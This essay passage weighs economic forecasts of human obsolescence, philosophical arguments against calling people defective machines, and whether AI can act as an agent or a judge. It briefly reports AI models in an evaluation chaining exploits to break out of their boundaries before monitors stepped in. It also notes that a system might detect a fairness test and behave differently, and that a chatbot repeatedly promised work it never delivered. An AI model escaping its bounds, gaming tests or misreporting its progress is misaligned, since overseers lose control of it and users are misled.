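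*A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

where *a* and *b* measure how much labour and capital contribute. Take *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, with land contributing the remaining 0.1. If AI multiplies both the workforce and capital by 1,000, wages fall by half, because everyone is crowded onto the same land. But a doubling of *A* would cancel the fall. Barnett therefore thinks that wages could well rise for many years while technology improves quickly, and expects them to fall once innovation approaches its physical limits.

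In a world of human workers, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because people would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so they remove that floor. Barnett expects them to produce more with each unit of energy than people, who tire, are often lazy and have memories poorly suited to modern work. This again compares people to machines, and it is fair as a prediction about hiring, because employers do rank workers by what they produce for the money. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

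Neither Barnett nor Restrepo concludes that people would have to be poor. Barnett mentions dividends, welfare payments and charity, while Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. But people who lived on such payments would depend on the institutions that Duvenaud fears will stop answering to them. Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the short run would probably look very good for the average person. He also conceded that people might keep a small share of the wealth forever, but he worries that they would be unable to defend it.

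### Work that people want people to do

Pessimists often compare workers with horses, which lost their jobs to engines. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks the comparison fails for some jobs. A passenger does not mind what pulls the carriage, but a patient or a pupil may care whether a human looks after them. In *What will be scarce?*, he uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where this matters, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live performance.

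Imas expects this sector to grow as machines make other things cheap. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. Rich households already spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education. Starbucks tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

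Imas and Graelin Mandel also asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent. People apparently felt that AI art could always be reproduced. This is good evidence about art, where people have always paid partly for the maker, but much weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, where the buyer also wants a result. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. Thompson and colleagues reply with the example of sport, where spectators pay partly to see humans struggle, and it is hard to imagine any amount of compute replacing that.

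Even a strong preference for people might not keep labour's share of income from falling. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, discussed this with Imas in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past, who might predict that people in a much richer society would have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people invented other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has remained negligible. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new products in the same way, though he says the outcome is uncertain.

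Imas accepts that labour's total share may fall and claims only that the relational sector, which already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States, will remain substantial. Imas gives the example of a doctor whose paperwork and phone calls are automated but who still delivers the diagnosis and comforts the patient. That would still be a job, but each doctor could see many more patients, so the number of jobs would depend on how much more of a doctor's time people wanted.

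*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the human advantage in hard-to-measure work and in checking AI output as precarious, because better AI leaves the checking to an ever smaller group of top experts.

### Jobs and labour's share of income so far

Workers have traditionally received about 60 percent of national income. Economists disagree about whether that share has fallen in recent decades or only appears to have fallen because of accounting changes. A narrower measure counts employees' pay and benefits but not what the self-employed earn. By that measure, American workers receive roughly half of gross domestic income, down from a peak around 1970.

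Employment has held up better. Imas told Patel in June 2026 that the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was the highest since its 2000 peak. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* says that historically, new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

Studies of the jobs most exposed to AI have reached different results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Both studies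 concern much weaker AI than companies can buy now.

High employment can also hide a lot of harm. Imas described how American telephone operators lost their work to automatic exchanges between 1920 and 1940. Most found other jobs, which would have looked like a success in the employment figures, but those jobs paid less.

Economists can't yet tell from these numbers which model is right. Labour's share could shrink while wages rise, as in Restrepo's model, and profits can grow for reasons unrelated to AI. Barnett's forecast allows for years of good wages before a collapse, so a strong job market now does not refute it. To test his prediction, Imas would need to know how much extra people will pay to keep a human in each kind of job, but he told Patel, "We don't have any data."

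### Whether anyone would be missed

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". In the model, this means output would hardly change. People miss a dead friend for reasons other than lost output, and they would still do so in an economy that needed neither the friend nor the mourners. Harari's useless class is useless to employers and generals, but its members could matter to one another as much as people do now.

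Wages are a poor guide to worth. The designer in the example did the same work with the same skill in both cases, but earned up to 16 dollars an hour when the AI's time was expensive and no more than 1.6 cents when it was cheap. If pay measured how much a person matters, the designer could matter less because a new data centre on another continent made AI time cheaper.

Duvenaud fears that people will nevertheless come to think this way. The resources that keep one "legacy human" alive might instead run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior, so keeping the human alive might start to look irresponsible. This is a prediction about what a future culture will believe, which is separate from the moral question of whether superior beings ought to replace people. Duvenaud's warning depends on people mattering whether or not anyone needs them, since otherwise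 it would be no catastrophe if institutions stopped serving them.

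## The objection that a person is not a defective machine

An employer can prefer a machine to a person without thinking that anything is wrong with the person. Those who compare people to machines usually go further and call people flawed, counting slow addition or a forgotten name as a fault. Critics reply that a flaw is a failure to meet some standard. A calculator that takes a minute to add two numbers is a bad calculator, because calculators are made to add quickly. A stone can't add at all, but this isn't a flaw, because stones aren't made to add.

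The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out in 1956 that "good" and "bad" depend on the noun they go with, as "small" does. A small elephant is an animal, but it isn't a small animal. In the same way, someone can be a bad calculator without being a bad human being. Anyone who concludes that people are defective because they score lower than machines on certain tasks has to show that those tasks are what people are for.

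### What a person could be for

A designer's intentions could provide a standard for judging whether a person is defective. In *Brains beyond computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2026) describes a machine as an artefact that someone made for a purpose, using knowledge and planning, and objects that nobody engineered living organisms. If he is right, people have no designer whose intentions they could fail to meet. Believers in a divine designer do have a standard, but it rarely concerns speed. The Westminster Shorter Catechism of 1647 says that the chief end of human beings is to glorify God and enjoy him for ever, which people can do regardless of how fast they work.

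People also give one another purposes. A firm hires a typist to type, and a typist who makes constant mistakes is bad at the job, but that standard no longer applies once the typist leaves. Farmers also impose purposes on animals. A cow that gives little milk may be a poor dairy cow and still be healthy.

Biology offers a standard that doesn't need a designer. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory in the 1980s that explains how a trait can malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favored earlier hearts for pumping.

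This standard compares an organ with what the same organ did in its owner's ancestors. By that measure people can have real defects, such as a blocked artery or a brain injury that prevents new memories from forming. But a healthy heart, which pumps about five litres a minute, isn't defective just because a fire engine can pump a thousand times as much. Some limits of memory and attention may even be adaptations.

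Biological functions also belong to parts of a person, and natural selection kept none of those parts for writing reports. On Millikan's theory, a report can get a function from its writer's intentions. A report full of errors may therefore fail at its function, but it doesn't follow that the writer has one. Someone might answer that a whole organism has the function of reproducing, but by that standard Isaac Newton failed because he had no children, and no computer has reproduced either.

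Aristotle thought that a human being as a whole does have a function. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks whether carpenters, eyes and hands could all have one while a human being has none. He looks for an activity peculiar to people, so he rules out feeding and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which animals also do. That leaves a life of activity guided by reason. Just as a good lyre player does well what every lyre player does, a person lives a good life by doing this activity well. For Aristotle, that means acting with courage, justice and practical wisdom over a complete life. An essay in Berfrois stresses that he located such ends in nature itself, and that medieval theologians later attributed them to the mind of God.

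The argument has gaps. People may have no function even if carpenters and eyes do. The elimination step also looks weaker now, because if machines can reason, reasoning is no longer peculiar to people. Aristotle could probably accept that, since he thought the gods reasoned too. On his view, people need to live well themselves, and a machine can't do that for them, just as one person's courage doesn't make another person brave.

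People can be flawed by Aristotle's standard, for example by being cruel or by repeatedly making bad decisions about their own lives. An AI adviser might expose such mistakes, some of them serious. They would still count as flaws because the person falls short of a good human life, not because the person is slower than the adviser.

### Parts that produce one another

A separate objection to step 1 of the machine comparison, the claim that a human being is a machine, goes back to Immanuel Kant. In sections 64 to 66 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant asks how a living thing differs from a watch. He begins with a tree, which produces other trees and grows by turning what it absorbs into its own substance. Its parts also depend on one another. The tree produces its leaves, but it dies if it loses them too often.

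In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it. A watch can't replace a lost part, repair itself or make other watches, and its parts come from a watchmaker. Kant calls a living thing an "organised and self-organising being", in which every part is both an end and a means. He thought people must judge organisms as if they had purposes, but that science could not prove nature has any. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* points out that theorists who now cite him to support a scientific account of purpose go against this part of his view.

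In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson treats purpose as a fact about organisms. He argues that an organism acts to keep itself going, whereas a machine serves whoever made or uses it. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner serve its owner. Nicholson concludes that a whole machine has a function but a whole organism doesn't, because the elephant, unlike the air conditioner, doesn't work for the good of something else.

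He adds that a machine keeps the same parts until someone changes them, while a body constantly breaks down and replaces its own material. An owner can switch a machine off and find it intact a year later, but an organism that stops working falls apart. A 1940s experiment on newts showed how far the whole organism can control its parts. Embryos with extra sets of chromosomes had fewer and larger cells, yet their organs were the normal size. A cross-section of one kidney duct normally had three to five cells in its wall. In embryos with five sets of chromosomes, one to three large cells stretched to form a duct of the same size.

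A thermostat also seems to pursue a goal, but Nicholson answers that similar behaviour can have very different causes. His example is Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck, which La Mettrie knew of. The duck swallowed grain and later released droppings, and it influenced debates about digestion. After Vaucanson's death, people discovered that the grain never reached the tail, which was loaded with fake droppings before each show.

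Nicholson accepts mechanism in the broad sense that organisms obey natural laws, and he thinks biologists learn a lot by studying organs as if they were machines. He objects to treating the whole organism as a machine, because an organism has its own norms, while a machine's norms come from outside it. It is therefore a mistake to call a person defective for failing an engineer's test. But Nicholson's own norm, that an organism should keep itself going, is not enough to judge a human life by, because it would imply that a firefighter who dies saving a child has malfunctioned.

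### The reply that only old machines are like this

The computer scientist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin think that Nicholson has described the machines of the last century. *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (Bongard and Levin, 2021) gives examples that fall between machines and living things. Engineers now evolve some devices instead of drawing a blueprint. A program generates random designs, scores them, and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Researchers have produced jet engines and robots this way.

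Bongard and Levin's own work goes further, because it produced living things that a computer designed. They and their colleagues had a program search for clusters of frog skin and heart muscle cells that would move quickly in a simulation. They then built the best designs from real cells by microsurgery. The clusters moved, and they looked and behaved nothing like tadpoles, even though nobody had altered their DNA.

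Bongard and Levin concede that some differences remain. In a body, cells and organs each pursue their own goals and make up for one another's failures, and engineers rarely build anything like that. Bongard and Levin expect this to change soon.

Bongard and Levin make a good case that no permanent line separates living things from machines. Nicholson could accept much of it, since he says that an artificial system that really produced and maintained itself would have norms of its own. But their examples don't show that people have a purpose set from outside. The programs that evolve jet engines score the designs against goals that people chose, so an engine that burns too much fuel is still a bad one. Bongard and Levin also redefine a machine as a system that magnifies or automates an agent's ability to change the world. By that definition, a person is a machine insofar as some agent uses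 them as one, which again raises the question of whose purpose sets the standard.

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin later rejected both sides of the dispute. He now treats calling something a machine as a proposal about which tools to use on it. In his view, an orthopaedic surgeon should see a body as a mechanical device, and a psychotherapist should not. If he is right, "people are machines" is useful guidance for the surgeon, but the machine comparison can't rely on it as a general truth about what people are.

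### Brains that are not computers

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues against computationalism. He thinks that nobody can separate what a brain does from what it is, unlike a computer's software and hardware, which its designers keep separate. For example, some neurons seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so an exact silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. Timing also matters to a brain, because it has to keep itself alive from moment to moment, whereas an algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps.

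Hinton similarly thinks that a brain's knowledge is inseparable from its particular neurons, but he considers this a disadvantage because nobody can copy that knowledge. Seth considers it evidence that the brain doesn't run a program. If Seth is right, the brain isn't a computer, and it is a mistake to describe it as a slow one.

Seth's main conclusion is that AI is unlikely to become conscious. Unless consciousness is a kind of computation, he expects a simulated brain to feel nothing, just as a simulated stomach digests nothing. He calls his view a minority one, admits he has no conclusive argument for it, and accepts that AI may already be intelligent in some ways.

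A simulated stomach can't digest a meal, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a chess program makes real moves. A machine can do a task without resembling a brain if the result of the task is information. Seth's argument therefore challenges the claim that people and computers are the same kind of thing, but has little effect on the claim that computers score higher.

### Feeling as a human advantage

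In *The human biological advantage over AI*, William Stewart (2024) grants that AI may come to surpass people on almost every measure but denies that this would make it superior. Stewart thinks the human advantage is the central nervous system, which lets people feel pain, fear and love with their whole bodies. Someone who has suffered knows what it means to hurt another person, and Stewart thinks lasting ethics is impossible without this knowledge. An AI could imitate concern, as a psychopath does, and drop it as soon as its calculations changed. Stewart concludes that only people are fit to be "leaders of the universe".

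It is reasonable to worry about giving power to something that nothing can hurt. But the psychopath is an awkward example for Stewart, because psychopaths have a central nervous system and human DNA. Having a nervous system, as mice also do, is evidently not enough for ethics.

Stewart also claims that engineers can never manufacture a nervous system, partly because duplicating its development might take a computer as large as the solar system and several hundred million years. But that estimate is for repeating evolution, and copying the nervous system that evolution produced could be far easier, as one develops in the womb in nine months.

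Stewart's defence of people has a deeper problem. It accepts that humans and machines compete for the top position and proposes a different test, which humans win. If engineers one day built a machine that could feel, people would lose that advantage. Aristotle's and Nicholson's arguments avoid this risk because the standard they apply to people doesn't depend on what a rival can do.

### The claim that machines can never match people

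In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject step 3 for general intelligence. They argue that mathematics cannot adequately model the human brain or the world it deals with. Computers can only run mathematical models, so on this view no computer will ever match human intelligence as a whole.

The argument turns on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate what happens otherwise with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances:

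average growth across all players = (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 per round

typical growth for one player over time = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round

Suppose every player starts with 100 dollars. After 100 rounds the expected average is about 13,000 dollars, but a player who wins half the rounds has 52 cents. A few huge winners raise the average, so it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary player will end up with.

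Landgrebe and Smith see a similar gap in machine learning. Engineers train a system to minimize its average error on a sample of cases. Statistical theory guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations unlike any in the sample, so the guarantee never applies.

Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith often cite the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, such as the brain. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and agree that the brain is physical, but they point out that the principle is unproven. Applying it would also require the right equations and the brain's starting state, which involves roughly 10^26 particles. Even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict the changing world around it.

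Critics are right that physics doesn't guarantee a working simulation of a brain. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that engineers will fail, and a system can do well on new cases without one, as people do.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument also depends on the premise that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating a brain. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) disputes this in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, arguing that a machine could get the same results by other means. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most what present mathematics cannot do. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Jonathan Simon (2023) doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as Landgrebe and Smith assume. Nobody can predict a hurricane perfectly, and computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with one. If these imperfect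 models are good enough for people, they may be good enough for an AI.

A later experiment also counts against Landgrebe and Smith (2019). Their paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, listed three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly: no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue, no collection of data could cover its variety, and much of what speakers mean never appears in their words. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time.

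That test lasted only five minutes and was in English, the language AI companies have the most data for. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a harder version in Finnish, with no time limit and games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. In 36 games, the judges identified the human 17 times, chose wrongly 16 times and were undecided 3 times, about what guessing would produce. Many judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a human writer, which misled them more often than it helped.

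The Finnish sample is small, and Segersven and Henttonen mention that other versions of the test have had different results. Landgrebe and Smith could also say that they meant dialogue in its full generality, which a text chat doesn't cover. Still, machines now converse convincingly enough to pass for people, which the 2019 paper said nobody could train them to do.

The 2026 essay, dated 9 October, makes the new prediction that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. Six weeks later, according to Understanding AI, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Claude could not have memorised that proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

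Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that their main thesis concerns open environments, such as a hospital ward or a parliament, which lack the fixed rules of mathematics. This reply would keep the thesis but abandon the prediction about unfamiliar text. It would also be little comfort to workers, because an employer can automate one task after another without a machine that matches human intelligence as a whole.

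### Horses and tractors

A mechanist can accept most of these objections and stop calling people flawed. People may be healthy organisms with no particular purpose, and machines may still do more and more of their tasks better. Farmers didn't need to think horses were defective to replace them with tractors. *If Anyone Builds It* takes roughly this position.

People also set standards for themselves. An accountant who wants the books to balance has made a real mistake when they don't, and may reasonably envy a machine's accuracy. Vallor has challenged the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on the separate question of whether such tasks capture what is most important about human intelligence.

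One can therefore forecast that humans will become economically and politically obsolete without calling them flawed, but there is one less argument for saying that their worth will become obsolete. A machine can make a clerk's job pointless, but if the clerk, as a person, has no function, there is none for a machine to take over. Successionists can still argue that more capable beings matter more, but they have to defend that as a claim about value against people who think that human dignity does not depend on ability.

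## The objection that task scores leave out agency

Vallor challenged Bengio at a machine learning conference in September 2023. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had begun warning lawmakers that people could lose control of "superhuman" AI within a few years. Vallor agreed that powerful, unreliable systems were dangerous, but she asked how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, Bengio interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations as a brain.

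Vallor argues that "superhuman" means having human powers plus others, or human powers to a higher degree. Cheetahs run faster than people, but nobody calls them superhuman. Rockets can fly as Superman does, but Vallor thinks Superman counts as superhuman because he also hopes, doubts and grieves as people do. Bengio's website, which she quotes, defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter similarly defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor objects that this definition leaves out most of what people do. Playing with a child, for example, has no market price, and a parent who treats it as a problem to solve as efficiently as possible is doing it wrong.

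Bengio's questions suggest an argument from computationalism. The brain is a physical system that produces everything on Vallor's list, including empathy and self-reflection. If it does so by computing, a silicon computer could in principle do the same. Vallor thinks computationalism is mistaken or incomplete, but she calls it a respectable view, and her objection does not depend on rejecting it.

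Bengio was asking what a machine could ever do, while Vallor was asking whether high task scores show that a machine has human powers. Both could be right, because silicon may be able to support everything a brain does, and a system that writes better software than most programmers may still have no empathy. Bengio's argument also doesn't support step 2 of the machine comparison, since computationalism doesn't imply a ranking.

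OpenAI's definition is reasonable for a forecast about jobs, since it describes roughly the point at which machines could replace most paid workers. It devalues people only if readers take it as an account of intelligence or of what a person is. Vallor's evidence that readers do this is mostly anecdotal. She says that when she tells audiences ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, someone usually answers, "But so are we." The definition also covers more than she allows, because it includes paid work such as nursing, teaching and judging, where it is harder to say whether the result is all that matters.

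### A prison sentence in Arizona

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons that one can weigh, own and answer for. A criminal case in Arizona shows what agency adds to task performance. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The judge sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on the video, which the court considered unreliable. *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (Bontke, 2026) reports that Horcasitas will have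 a new sentencing hearing.

If we treat sentencing as a task, the output is a number of years, and a computer program could easily have produced the same number. But the appeals court objected to one of the judge's reasons. A judge who relied only on sound evidence might reach the same ten and a half years, and that sentence could stand.

Judges also have to decide what a sentence is for. It can deter other drivers, keep a dangerous man away from the public, mark how serious the killing was or give him a chance to reform. These aims may require sentences of different lengths. The law sets limits and usually lists the aims, but it rarely fixes how much each one counts in a particular case. Someone has to decide that before a program could find the sentence that best serves the aims.

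Finally, Horcasitas could appeal the decision, and a higher court could examine the judge's reasons and reject one of them. This accountability is limited. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so they answer for them mainly by giving reasons and accepting correction. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court applied this immunity even to a judge accused of leaving a whole ruling to AI.

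### Deciding and choosing, reckoning and judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, argued against computer judges in 1976. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his book of that name, explains his distinction between deciding, which is a programmable computation, and choosing, which comes from judgment and can take account of emotions and other things that mathematics leaves out. In the Arizona case, working out which sentences the law allowed was deciding in Weizenbaum's sense, while determining how much a family's forgiveness should count was choosing.

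Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum as granting that computers can make judicial decisions and may get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Better results would not meet this objection, since it concerns the basis of the decision rather than whether it is correct. But Weizenbaum still needs to explain what is wrong with that basis.

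Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if an AI system could accurately predict what a good judge would decide, its prediction would still come from correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts. An accurate prediction that a good judge would impose a ten-year sentence is evidence that good reasons for that sentence exist, but it does not give the defendant those reasons. This objection is strong against a system that outputs only a number, but weaker against one that also gives reasons a higher court can check.

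The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he defines judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. According to Schrier's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Smith thinks machines cannot judge because they don't "give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland. An animal may die if it misreads its surroundings, but a program loses nothing when it mislabels a photograph.

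However, judges don't suffer the sentences they impose, and courts disqualify judges who have a personal stake in a case. So the commitment that Smith's argument requires must be a concern to get the decision right, and it is less obvious that only a creature with a vulnerable body could have that. Smith allows that an artificial system might one day have genuine judgment. He claims that the approaches to AI known in 2019, when he published his book, would not produce it, however much data or computing power engineers added.

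### A line that ability cannot cross

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, tries to draw a line between people and machines that holds however capable machines become. A flight controller can keep an aircraft stable very reliably, but Fenoglio calls this "operational performance rather than normative agency". Normative agency requires belonging to a practice in which participants make commitments, ask one another for reasons and hold one another to account. When people use a language model, only they judge whether its output is correct and answer for acting on it. The output also has no standing until someone adopts it. If a judge asked a chatbot to draft a ruling, the draft would have no legal force until the judge adopted it, and it would then be the judge's ruling.

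Fenoglio applies this to a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During an evaluation, AI models pursuing a benchmark goal chained together unforeseen exploits and broke out of their intended boundaries before human monitors stepped in. Fenoglio describes this as unsupervised execution of a goal people had set, within permissions people had configured. People could lose control of the models for a time and still be responsible for what happened.

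Advances in AI can't refute Fenoglio's claim, because he says that no behaviour would show that a machine had become an agent. He treats agency as a position in a social practice, which a machine cannot obtain just by performing better. His argument therefore doesn't identify anything that machines are unable to do, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give them such a position. The fact that people set a machine's goals also matters less than he suggests. Legislatures write the laws that judges apply, and clients tell lawyers what to pursue, but judges and lawyers are still agents.

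### Machines that plan, revise and explain

On a less demanding definition, some machines are already agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines agency as behaviour that a system selects, orders and revises in relation to an aim. A thermostat does not qualify because it only reacts, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview model plausibly qualifies. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, report that in testing the model found serious vulnerabilities in all the major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, almost always without human guidance after the first prompt. Vallor describes AI tools as answering the questions people choose to ask, which fits such a system poorly. But a system can plan and revise without owning its reasons or answering for them.

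AI systems can also explain their decisions, although the explanations may not be accurate. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in an April 2026 lecture that it is unclear whether the reasons a language model gives are the ones that led to its decision. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he sees a similar gap between how human judges publicly justify their decisions and how they reach them. Unreliable explanations are a serious fault in both human and AI judges, so an unreliable explanation cannot by itself show that only people act for reasons.

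Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make the most developed case that agency does not require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens need two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, which includes acting because of fair principles, not merely in line with them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good.

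Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read Rawls as wanting citizens who would keep to fair terms even when they could gain by breaking them. A machine could have that lasting disposition without feeling anything. Proof that it was acting from principle may be too much to ask, since Kant thought people could not be certain even of their own motives. Researchers could at least test a machine more thoroughly than they could test a judge, by running it through many versions of a case in which fairness sometimes works against its interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might detect the test and behave differently.

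As for choosing ends, they describe an artist devoted to the work and indifferent to personal happiness. This conception of a good life doesn't refer to feelings, so they think a machine without feelings could hold one like it. The example shows only that someone's goals need not be about feelings. The artist can still be disappointed when a painting fails, so a critic can accept that a machine could pursue the same goal and still doubt that the outcome would matter to it.

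Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that current AI systems have either moral power, and they expect engineers would have to design for these powers deliberately. They therefore agree with Smith about existing machines, but disagree with anyone who infers from the lack of feeling that no machine could ever be an agent.

The law might treat machines as agents before anyone settles whether they have moral agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency from moral agency, so a machine could have the first without the second. Companies already sign contracts and face lawsuits, though nobody thinks they have feelings. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) objects that punishment cannot make a machine suffer, so responsibility has to stay with the people who build and use it. A company cannot suffer either, but a fine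 takes money from its owners. If a legally independent machine had no owner, the courts might have nobody to hold accountable.

### Objections that better machines could remove

Some objections to AI judges concern faults that engineers may fix. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are "not yet fit" for judges' chambers. This may be good advice to courts now, but the word "yet" implies that a later model might be fit.

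On some legal tasks, AI already makes fewer mistakes than judges. In one of Posner's experiments, participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a complex case. The judges disagreed with one another and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. People who defend human judges by listing things only humans can do will probably have to keep removing items from the list.

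It is not always clear which behaviour counts as an error. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the earlier researchers had found the opposite with the judges. GPT-4o did better if judges should only apply the rules. But Posner notes that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The experiment can't determine how much sympathy should count, because that is one of the choices a judge has to make.

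### When a patient prefers the machine

Better results may still matter more than agency to the people they affect. A cancer patient can reasonably prefer a machine that misses fewer tumours to a doctor who will take responsibility for missing one. Taking responsibility does not undo the harm of a missed tumour, and people value answerability partly because it makes professionals more careful. If a machine is more reliable without being answerable, much of the reason for insisting on a human doctor disappears.

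A machine may estimate more accurately than a doctor how many months another round of chemotherapy would give a dying patient, but the patient still has to decide whether those months are worth spending in hospital. The machine can help by explaining the options clearly and at length, as a good doctor would, but the patient chooses the goal of treatment. Some patients want to talk to someone who will also die one day and knows it, but others may not, and a general theory of agency gives no grounds for overruling them.

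Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants most often reported that AI gave them a stronger sense of agency, or control over their lives, and those who felt this way rarely changed how they used chatbots after serious errors. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She made it herself and kept using the chatbot.

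These were people's own impressions. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, warn that feeling more capable may not mean having lasting ability or real power. One participant had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Participants rarely felt more powerful in relation to society. A German actor who used AI daily described "a feeling of powerlessness" about where the technology was heading.

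### Who may decide for a community

A patient who follows a machine's advice has chosen to do so, and the consequences fall mainly on the patient. Horcasitas did not choose his judge, and the state punishes him on behalf of everyone in Arizona. Greater skill does not give anyone the right to punish him. A law professor who knows more criminal law than the judge still cannot sentence Horcasitas, and the same would be true of any machine, however good its decisions. Because this limit applies to people too, it does not depend on their having some special power that machines lack.

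After a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases, Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines on AI. Their central principle, according to Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, is that judging is the exclusive responsibility of judges. Judges may use AI to translate or polish text they have written, but not to weigh evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Better systems could stop inventing cases, but the principle would apply to them just as much.

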